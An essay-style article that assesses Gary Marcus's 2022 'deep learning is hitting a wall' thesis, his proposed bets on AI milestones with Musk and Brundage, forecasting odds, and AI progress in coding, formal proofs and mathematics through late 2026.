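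Questions about a famous novel may not test whether a model can follow the story, because it may have read thousands of pages about the book. One commenter on Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* thought a chatbot could explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands from study guides and term papers alone. Scott Alexander assumed in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) that Marcus meant a new novel that nobody had yet discussed.

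Marzena Karpinska and colleagues ran such a test in 2024. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical statements about them, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it judged both statements in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8 percent, while human readers scored about 97 percent on a sample. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so its score is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The design is still right for this condition because it uses books that are hard to look up and statements written by people who have read them.

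Current models probably meet both conditions if the judge is lenient. A strict judge could fail them for one invented detail, and Marcus did not specify how many mistakes "reliably" allows. Musk never took the bet, so nobody has had to choose the films, the novels or the pass mark.

### Cooking in a strange kitchen

The cooking task extends a test by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. Matthew Barnett wrote exact terms for Marcus's version on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces them. A robot has to prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, in at least three kitchens it did not see in training. It gets up to a week to learn where things are. It may take at most 30 percent longer than a professional and spoil at most 1 percent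 of the dishes.

The 1 percent limit is harder to check than it looks. A robot that ruins one dish in ten still has a 12 percent chance of cooking twenty without a failure. To be 95 percent sure that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, the judges would have to watch a robot cook about 300 dishes in a row without ruining one.

Robots have made some progress in kitchens. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot, controlled by a neural network, that put dishes in the sink and wiped up spills in homes it had not been trained in. Cooking is much harder than tidying, because food burns if the robot is slow, and knives and hot oil are dangerous. In 2026 Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots. Brooks answered that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person. Of the five tasks, cooking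 is the one AI is furthest from managing, but the side betting on AI can win without it.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

Programming has changed the most since 2022. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code or using the internet, and hidden tests check whether the copy behaves like the original. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that this took 14 hours and cost $251, and that a human engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. In another run on one of the largest programs, a model worked for 19 days with no human help.

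The same model had the best overall result on MirrorCode, solving 56 percent of the tasks. It did far worse on ProgramBench, a similar test from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, which *New benchmark out* describes. None of nine models fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs, some of which are as large as the database SQLite. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95 percent of the checks on only 3 percent of the programs, or about six. The typical attempt was 1,173 lines long, well short of Marcus's 10,000.

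Results like these go out of date within months. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a researcher at METR looked back at forecasts from January 14, when the best model measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around five hours. By February, the researcher already felt that the forecasts for the whole year were "much too conservative". However, succeeding half the time is not succeeding "reliably", and both rebuilding tests give the model a finished program that shows exactly what the new one should do, which Marcus's non-expert does not have.

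Tests also cannot show that code is free of bugs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification can cover all of them, with a computer-checked proof that the code always has a certain property. This used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

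This is the best evidence that AI could one day meet the condition as written, but it falls short in two ways. First, Claude proved only particular security properties, such as that certain test programs for one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program can have that property and still calculate someone's tax wrongly. Second, Claude checked existing code, while Marcus wanted new code that does what a non-expert asked for. Someone has to turn that request into an exact specification before anyone can prove that the code meets it, and the proof will not reveal mistakes in the specification.

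The creator of the Manifold market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called the original wording silly and untestable, and replaced it with a standard of no more bugs than a human programmer would leave. That is closer to Marcus's definition of AGI, which compares AI's reliability with people's. Human programmers seldom write 10,000 lines without a bug, so nearly all of them would fail the literal standard too. AI may already meet the looser standard on some kinds of program, but it does not meet the literal one.

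### Turning published proofs into checkable form

A textbook can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the writer has to state the claim exactly: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The writer then supplies k = m + n and justifies the algebra. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from theorems in its library. Research papers leave out many steps that experts can fill in, and they often rely on results not yet written in Lean.

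In 2026, AI quickly produced Lean versions of its own discoveries. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and that a Lean version existed the next day. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, also with a Lean version. Both are long, research-level proofs, so length and difficulty alone no longer prevent AI from putting a proof into Lean.

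Marcus's task was slightly different because it involved formalizing other people's proofs. A model that has just found a proof can fill in the steps it skipped, or look for a different proof if the first is hard to formalize. With someone else's paper, it has to work out the reasoning the author skipped with words like "clearly". "Arbitrary" proofs also include wrong ones, which nobody can formalize without repairing them first.

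AI systems have also done impressive work translating existing mathematics into a form computers can check. In January 2024 Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich set out to translate into Lean a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. After 18 months they had made partial progress. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had finished the translation in three weeks, with mathematicians supplying an outline and some guidance. Josef Urban reported in January 2026 that language models had written about 130,000 lines of checkable topology in two weeks, working from a standard textbook, for about $100 in subscription fees. But textbooks and famous theorems are explained more carefully than the average paper.

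Even a proof that Lean accepts may not be a correct translation. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person or another model still has to confirm that this statement is the one in the paper. If the translator leaves out a difficult case, Lean may accept a proof of an easier theorem.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about the condition, and he and Davis agreed on a narrower test for Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage. AI must convert all of 20 papers from different areas that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries, or within a few pages' reach of them. This removes the problem of missing background but makes the test very hard to pass. A system with a 97 percent success rate on such papers would have only a 54 percent chance of passing, and one with a 90 percent success rate would have a 12 percent chance. The version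 in Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* requires AI to convert three-quarters of the proofs in new mathematics preprints, which a system with a 90 percent success rate would do easily. The evidence of 2026 suggests that AI is close to Manifold's standard but leaves it unclear whether it is close to Litt and Davis's.

### What forecasters expected

When Barnett put the five conditions on Metaculus in June 2022, forecasters there thought Musk would probably win. Alexander said that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking Musk's place. The odds later rose for every condition except cooking. By December 2024, 402 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, and about 300 answered the cooking question.

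| AI will manage this before 2030 | Odds on Metaculus |
|---|---|
| Follow a film | 99% (December 2024) |
| Follow a novel | 99% (December 2024) |
| Cook in any kitchen | 27% (October 2024), 26% (July 2025) |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 88% (October 2024), 95% (September 2025) |
| Convert proofs from the literature | 83% (October 2024), 90% (January 2025) |
| More than two of the five | 96% (January 2025) |

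All these forecasts came before the Lean proofs and long programming runs of 2026. They are evidence of what interested amateurs and experts expected under Barnett's terms, which were more exact than Marcus's. The title of the last question does not include Marcus's current requirement that a single system do the tasks. That requirement would probably make little difference, since the same general-purpose models already handle video, books, code and proofs.

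### The bet with Miles Brundage

Musk ignored the offer, but Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, accepted a similar one. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 10 in 11 chance (about 91 percent) of winning. The terms are good for Marcus even if he thinks he will probably lose, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

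They left out cooking and other physical work because progress there depends on hardware. They kept the other four tasks from the Musk list in similar form.

| Task | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarize it without spoilers | Good scores on tests of long videos; humor and spoilers are harder to score |
| Follow a new novel | Probably, on a lenient reading |
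| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as The New York Times's, without inventing anything | Fluent, but models still make things up |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, an old game, with access to its source code |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Possible with checking, but courts keep finding invented cases |
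| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Long programs, but not reliably free of bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | A matter for the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | A matter for the judges' taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Solutions to famous problems in mathematics |
| Convert proofs from the literature | Close, but the test requires 20 papers out of 20 |

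For Brundage to win, AI can fail at most two of the ten tasks. So even if it manages the other seven, it must succeed at one of the three that call for a prize-winning book, screenplay or discovery, with little or no human involvement. This makes the bet much harder for Brundage to win than the Musk offer would have been for Musk. In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance.

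*2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus also predicted no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On September 2, 2026, he wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Six days later OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Anthropic's verification report and most of the year's other major proofs came later in the autumn, so his count no longer reflects the evidence.

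The Navier–Stokes proof is a strong candidate for the discovery task, though the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Wright (2026) reported in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* that even a mathematician involved in the dispute thought "the game is up".

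If the judges accept a mathematical discovery, Brundage still needs all seven remaining tasks other than the prize-worthy book and screenplay, or six of those seven and either the book or the screenplay. Several of the seven require work with no invented facts or bugs, and models are still weakest at this. The judges have wide discretion. Even if nobody tried a task, they may consider whether it was feasible by the deadline with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. With 13 months to go, Marcus is still more likely to win, but his chances are lower than they were before September.

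### What the bets could settle

In the Musk list, Marcus set a date and a test for his doubts about comprehension, so if an AI follows new films and novels as well as people do, he can't easily say that it lacks the comprehension he meant. Precise terms also make it easier to admit a mistake. Barnett and a colleague had bet that AI progress would be slow, as measured by numerical thresholds on a set of tests. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that they would very likely lose because he had not noticed that AI would pass the thresholds if past trends simply continued. Litt also changed his mind. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August 2026 he had conceded a bet, made the year before, about whether AI could write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal.

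Bets about taste are harder to make precise. *Hurtling through 2026* sets a personal threshold for creative work, a text adventure with ten hours of play that the forecaster considers as good as the game *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models asked to judge the forecasts agreed that no AI had met it. Naming one game gives people a specific work to compare against, unlike "Pulitzer-caliber". Metaculus annulled a question by LordNPython (2023) about when a free and public AI would be able to write working programs of 50,000 lines, so forecasters who had thought about it for a year got no answer.

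Even a task with an exact pass mark can also be a poor measure of the ability people care about. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a popular programming test made from real bugs in public code. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, so a higher score might mean only that a model had seen more of the answers. The same could happen with questions about a film that people have already discussed online. It is less likely with a new proof or a private program, because no answer has been published.

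None of the five conditions depends on whether the system is a neural network or a hybrid. Marcus has limited some later predictions to a particular method. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his prediction that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029, though other designs may do better. Traders gave it a 67 percent chance in March 2026. To settle it, someone would have to test a model without its search engine, code tools and proof checker, and few people will be using models that way by then.

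## How "hitting a wall" was used in later debates, 2023 to 2026

Marcus's bets had dates and terms, but nobody agreed on a test for the title of his essay. From 2023 on, journalists, investors and company heads argued over whether AI was "hitting a wall", and they used the phrase for at least four different claims:

- Prediction error stops falling as developers add parameters, data and computing power.
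- Larger models still come out better, but by less each time.
- Certain errors, such as hallucinations, persist even as models improve in other ways.
- AGI will need new ideas.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In 2022 LeCun said both that progress was speeding up and that the field was missing fundamental concepts. The claims also require different evidence. Researchers can measure prediction error, compare larger models with smaller ones and count mistakes, but nobody can be sure what AGI requires until someone builds it.

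### GPT-4 and the call for another breakthrough

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, a year and four days after the essay. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, up from 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A reader commenting on one of Marcus's newsletter posts argued that such a large advance had refuted the essay's title.

The reader had a good case, because GPT-4, the next big advance, finished training in August 2022, five months after Marcus wrote that the field might already be near a point of diminishing returns. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy, and truthfulness was one of the measures on which Marcus had thought scaling was faltering. But OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still hallucinated and made reasoning errors, so the release did not refute the claim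 that errors persist. It was also a poor test of pure scaling, because OpenAI kept the model's size and much of its training method secret.

That November, Sam Altman told an audience in Cambridge, England, that AGI would take another breakthrough, though he thought large language models still had a lot of room to improve. Marcus called this the "sweetest vindication of all" in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, but later granted in the comments that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus". Altman had agreed with Marcus only that AGI needs new ideas, and his remark about room to improve contradicts the idea of an imminent slowdown.

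In the post, Marcus moved between three of the four claims without saying so. He wrote that hallucinations were "still rampant", that Bill Gates did not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, and that Altman wanted a breakthrough. He treated all three as support for one thesis, though Gates could have been wrong about GPT-5 and Altman right about AGI. Marcus gave Gates's forecast extra weight because he assumed Gates had seen drafts of GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release for another 21 months.

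Marcus also summarized the essay in six points. He wrote that he had argued that scale was not everything, that nobody had solved compositionality, that hallucinations, unreliability and misinformation would continue, and that large language models would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm. The list is fair, though compositionality was a small part of the essay. He also remembered suggesting that deep learning "might be approaching a wall", which matches the hedges in the body of the essay but not its unhedged title.

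### The report card of March 2024

In *Two years later*, published on the essay's second anniversary, Marcus acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", citing GPT-4, the video generator Sora and Claude 3. He wrote that this was "not really what the paper was about". He now described its subject as the obstacles to general intelligence and the reasons scaling would not be enough.

Marcus graded several of his essay's statements generously. He marked the statement that GPT-3 was prone to toxic language "still true, with some progress", and added that toxic language was harder to provoke in ordinary use. He had named toxicity as one of the measures on which scaling was faltering, so this was progress on a problem he had chosen himself. For his claim that scaling might not solve the problems in the essay, he cited Gates, Altman, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had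 all accepted that "a plateau might be coming". The possibility in 2024 of a future plateau is weak support for his 2022 statement that the field "may already be running into scaling limits".

The softer title he had in mind would have allowed for progress in some directions, which is a bigger change than "slightly" implies. Few deep learning researchers would have mocked it in 2022, since LeCun and others were making the same point.

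### The slowdown reports of November 2024

On November 9, 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought Orion was not reliably better at certain tasks, such as coding. Two days later, Reuters reported that three people had told it of "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4, according to CNN's *AI is hitting a wall* (2024). Bloomberg then reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic.

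A shortage of fresh training text was one suspected cause. OpenAI had tried to make up for it with synthetic data, text written by other models. Anonymous employees said this made Orion too much like its predecessors, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

These reports described smaller gains from larger models, but other writers made the claim stronger when they repeated it. Reuters had paraphrased Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company that May, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Beebom's *LLM Scaling Has Hit a Wall; What’s Next For ChatGPT?* (2024) put the paraphrase in quotation marks, as if it were his own words. Reuters did quote Sutskever directly as saying that the age of scaling was over, but also that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

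Seventeen days after the report on Orion, one company's unfinished model, Sparks (2024) extended the forecast to the whole field in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*. Sparks wrote that Orion was not reliably outperforming GPT-4, omitting the earlier report's limit to certain tasks, and concluded that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be ending.

*Nvidia's boss dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* (The Economist, 2024) gave the phrase another meaning, that the scaling laws had reached a limit. It quoted Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, asking whether "we hit the wall with scaling laws". Strictly, a scaling law predicts a model's error on text, or loss, and none of the reports included a measurement of it. OpenAI's record, published two years later, shows that the company's loss hardly improved in this period, though Anthropic's kept falling. The leaks therefore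 described OpenAI well but were a poor guide to deep learning in general.

Altman responded on November 14 with a post on X, "there is no wall". Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) described it as an apparent response to fears about the performance of new models. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, a message to a mailing list for linguists, read it more broadly, as a statement that AI would keep advancing to superhuman ability and beyond. Both readings are consistent with the reports, because Orion could disappoint while OpenAI made progress in another way, and the company had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September.

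Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no evidence that progress was leveling off, but he also said that it "could stop at any time" and that he wondered about this whenever his company trained a new model. The investor Marc Andreessen thought the available models were all "hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". That could mean that the leading models had stopped improving or that competitors had caught up with them, and in late 2024 it was hard to tell which.

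Marcus took the reports as confirmation. He told TIME that AI had finally "hit a wall", as he had warned since 2022. He admitted he had not known when it would happen and that "we did get some more progress", but said, "Now it seems like we are stuck."

"Stuck" was a clearer claim than anything in the essay, and new results contradicted it within weeks. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. François Chollet had designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for systems that rely on memorized patterns. If Marcus meant only that larger models were no longer bringing large gains, o3's results do not refute him, because OpenAI credited them to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

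Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this distinction three days later, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. Clark wrote that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining fewer points on hard tests than earlier models did. He thought the claim was false in a larger sense, because developers could now also scale the computing power a model uses after training. Fortune (2025) reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI likewise called o1 "a new scaling paradigm", though he said plenty of research problems were still unsolved.

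Clark described the situation more accurately than either the headlines or Altman's post, but he also broadened the meaning of "scaling", which in 2022 had referred only to training. If the word covers every productive use of computing power, almost any advance in AI counts as a success for scaling. Marcus could help his own case by narrowing it. If "scaling" means only what OpenAI did to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, anything new that works counts as evidence that scaling has failed.

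### The five vindications

In February 2025, Marcus argued in a post that the previous three months had vindicated the essay in five ways. The first was that even Nadella now agreed, "almost word for word", that scaling laws are observations and not laws of physics. Marcus acknowledged that test-time compute was helping "to some degree", but counted this in his favor because it showed that the field had needed new techniques.

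Marcus also saw a victory for hybrids in the rule-based rewards that DeepSeek had used to train R1. He reported that a paper on tariffs written by OpenAI's Deep Research apparently contained many made-up numbers, and that the system had trouble keeping track of which athletes had played for which teams and when. Of his points, the one about errors has the best support in the 2022 essay, which warned of both made-up facts and bad reasoning. His examples show that such errors still occurred, but not whether they had become rarer.

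The last two claimed vindications fit the essay less well. Marcus admitted that GPT-4 was "one more huge advance" since 2022, but argued that a single leap was "broadly consistent" with his warnings because there was still no GPT-5. In 2022 he had not ruled out another leap, but a reader who relied on his remark about diminishing returns would not have expected the largest advance in the field's history within a year. The fifth was that rival companies had caught up with one another and started a price war. By Marcus's account, he did not spell out this consequence until 2023 and 2024, so it cannot vindicate the essay.

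Later that month, Marcus wrote of the scaling laws in Fortune (2025), "I always knew it couldn't last forever." In 2022 he had written that they "might not hold forever", so the later wording recasts a caution as a forecast. Even a forecast would not have been new in 2022, because Kaplan and colleagues had said in 2020 that their curve must eventually flatten.

Marcus gave better evidence around this time for a slowdown at OpenAI. *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* pointed out that GPT-5 had still not appeared, though OpenAI had billions of dollars, strong competitors and every reason to release such a model if it could build one. Marcus compared its absence to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. The claim in this title is much narrower than the one in 2022, because it concerns one method at one company. The later record of OpenAI's losses suggests that the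 claim was right, or at least that the company had failed to scale up.

### Who coined "diminishing returns"

Around the end of 2024, Marcus claimed credit for the phrase "diminishing returns" as well as the forecast. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he said he had "coined" the phrase in the 2022 essay and that everyone had dismissed him for it.

Marcus used the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay, but he did not coin it. Economists have used it since the nineteenth century. It also appears in a quotation from Chollet, dated December 18, 2017, that opens Marcus's 2018 paper. Chollet wrote that on the problems where deep learning had made the greatest difference, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017".

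Marcus was not the first to apply the phrase to large language models either, if that is what he meant. Kaplan and colleagues had used it in 2020 for models whose size grows while their data stays fixed. At most, he was early in suggesting that returns from scaling language models as a whole were diminishing. The best-known replies in 2022 were mostly jokes about the essay's title and did not dismiss him for using that phrase.

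### GPT-5 and "Gary Marcus was right"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after Altman had compared it to an expert with a doctorate. Many users were disappointed, and some wanted the older models back. This was partly because OpenAI had removed those models from ChatGPT without warning, and because the software meant to send hard questions to a slower, more careful version of GPT-5 broke down on the first day.

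The press treated the disappointment as news about the whole field. New Scientist saw signs that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, did not seem to strengthen models as thoroughly as scaling once had. He compared it to souping up a Toyota Camry, which he said would never turn the car into a Ferrari.

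In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus enjoyed the change. He wrote that "Gary Marcus was right" memes were everywhere and that a reader had designed a form for people who wanted to apologize to him. His review of GPT-5 had drawn more than 163,000 views. He cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and wrote that the 76 percent had been right.

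GPT-5 was not AGI, but that does not show that all larger models will fall short too. It was also a bad test of size because, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, the model once called Orion. The table compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 as evidence for each of the four claims.

| Claim | GPT-4, compared with GPT-3 | GPT-5, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
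| Prediction error stops falling | No, it fell as OpenAI had predicted | Partly supported, since OpenAI's loss changed little |
| Larger models bring smaller gains | No sign of it | Hardly tested, since OpenAI relied more on other methods |
| Errors persist | Yes, but there were fewer | Yes, but there were fewer again |
| AGI needs new ideas | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5's gains seemed small partly because many users compared it with o3 rather than GPT-4. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Its estimates rose about thirtyfold with each step, from about nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Users who moved to GPT-4 had seen little in between except GPT-3.5, but many who tried GPT-5 had already used o3, whose estimate was about an hour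 and a half. The GPT-5 estimate is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and it covers only tasks that a program can check. Marcus cited other work by METR, which found that models do much better on coding tests than on real projects.

### The replies of late 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote on X that the jump from the previous version was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". He credited better pretraining as well as post-training, which bears directly on the reports of a year earlier. Google published no loss figures that outsiders could use to check his claim. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and METR estimated that it could manage tasks of nearly five hours, about twice as long as GPT-5, which had come out less than four months before.

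The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote a general reply at about this time but did not publish it until December 2026. He counted three supposed walls, in March 2022, late 2024 and August 2025, and noted that measured abilities kept rising through all of them. His explanation is that "AI progress" is the sum of many separate improvements. Each starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off, but researchers have usually found the next one before the last runs out. The 2024 reports could therefore be right about pretraining at OpenAI even though progress continued, because reasoning models had just begun to improve.

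Lovely's main example is Moore's law, which Marcus had used for the opposite purpose in 2022, stressing that the trend eventually slowed. Lovely emphasizes that people predicted its end for decades and that engineers replaced one exhausted method after another. They agree on the history of chips, but nobody can use it to predict how many more good ideas AI researchers will find. Lovely concedes that nobody knows when progress will stop.

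Marcus declared victory in December, after NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. In his post on the death of "scale is all you need", he wrote of the plan to reach AGI by scaling, "I said it would never work. It didn't." He cited the growing doubts of well-known researchers, among them Rich Sutton, whose *The Bitter Lesson* many advocates of scaling had relied on. He also cited surveys in which most companies saw little return on their spending on AI. The researchers' doubts concern the need for new ideas, while the surveys measure financial returns, which can be poor even when the tool a company bought is improving quickly.

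### Faster progress in 2026

METR revised its estimates in early 2026 and found that the length of the tasks models can manage had doubled about every four months since 2023. Its first estimate, for the period since 2019, had been a doubling every seven months. OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall several times faster. By November 19, Mowshowitz had written in *AI #195* that capabilities were "advancing scary fast" and that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

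Marcus claimed the acceleration as a success for his own side. On May 12 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since GPT-4 and "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". He counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the language model. Line count is a poor measure of how much the symbolic code contributes, because much of the code in any such product handles displays, permissions and the like. But Claude Code relies on ordinary software to search files and run programs, so it is reasonable to call it a hybrid.

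Two weeks later, the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted a parable in which a lead AI developer's model gets poor benchmark results and the neighbors say they are sorry that deep learning is hitting a wall. The parable seems to be modelled on the old tale of a farmer whose neighbors alternately offer sympathy and congratulations, always too soon. Marcus (2026) replied that neurosymbolic AI was "saving deep learning from hitting the wall", exactly as he had written in 2022. The next day Marcus added that he did not see the laboratories' use of symbolic tools as a failure, and that people would soon forget they had ever argued against it.

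The essay did recommend hybrids and ended with some optimism about them. But "exactly" is too strong, because the title mentions only the wall, not hybrids as a way past it. In late 2024 Marcus had taken slow progress as confirmation of his thesis, but in these 2026 posts he took fast progress as confirmation. The two are consistent if the thesis is that language models stall on their own and advance when developers add symbols. Testing that would require separating the effect of the added symbols from that of better neural networks, which Marcus does not attempt in these posts.

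Marcus has also given different accounts of what the essay was mainly about. In a 2025 article for Communications of the ACM, he wrote that its central motivation was the failure of neural networks on cases unlike their training data. In his May 2026 post about people who misremember the essay, he said it was mainly about pure scaling and symbolic tools, not revenue, and called its substance "100% correct". The essay does contain all three themes, but neither account mentions its suggestion that deep learning was near the limits of scaling, the part that fared worst.

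Not everyone agreed in 2026 that scaling was going well. On November 10, a panel of 12 experts led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published the latest assessment of the field by AI100, a hundred-year study based at Stanford. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the panel's view that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but was running short of new, high-quality data, and that computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. The panel expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Data could be scarce and computing power too expensive even if each further increase in scale still improved the models as much as the scaling laws predict.

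The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it, and OpenAI published its loss figures 12 days later.

### From scaling to profits

By then Marcus was writing mostly about money. He dates this argument to August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI might be a financial dud. He reasoned that companies using similar methods and data could not keep a lead and would have to compete on price. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on November 13, argued that this had happened. Prices were lower, competition was greater and profits remained "elusive", while Anthropic had reportedly spent $10 billion developing one family of models. He thought a bubble was bursting. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 percent in six months, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54 percent.

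Marcus admitted one mistake, that high valuations had lasted "a lot longer" than he expected, and warned that he might be wrong about the timing again. The AI100 panel gives him some support, since it concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". The fall in share prices is weaker evidence, because Marcus attributed much of it to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the US elections, neither of which affects how well a neural network works. Companies can also lose money because they are spending heavily on better models, so a lack of profit would not show that the models had stopped improving.

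Marcus was less sure what to make of that autumn's mathematical results. After OpenAI released a large collection of proofs on October 6, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the new system might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method, training data or how often the system failed. The objection is sound, because without those details outsiders could check the proofs but could not tell how well the method would work on other problems.

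On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to the IBM computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months and had relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Few other fields have a comparable library or can check an answer so exactly.

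His point about checking is good, and he says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The comparison with Deep Blue is less apt, because that machine could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write software and draft contracts. Marcus had called the proof "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages. Within a week, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page.

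Marcus ended his post by writing that the proof had barely moved Anthropic's shares, and that AI was still neither trustworthy enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify the investment. His complaint about trustworthiness goes back to the 2022 essay, but he added the one about profitability later, as he had said in May.
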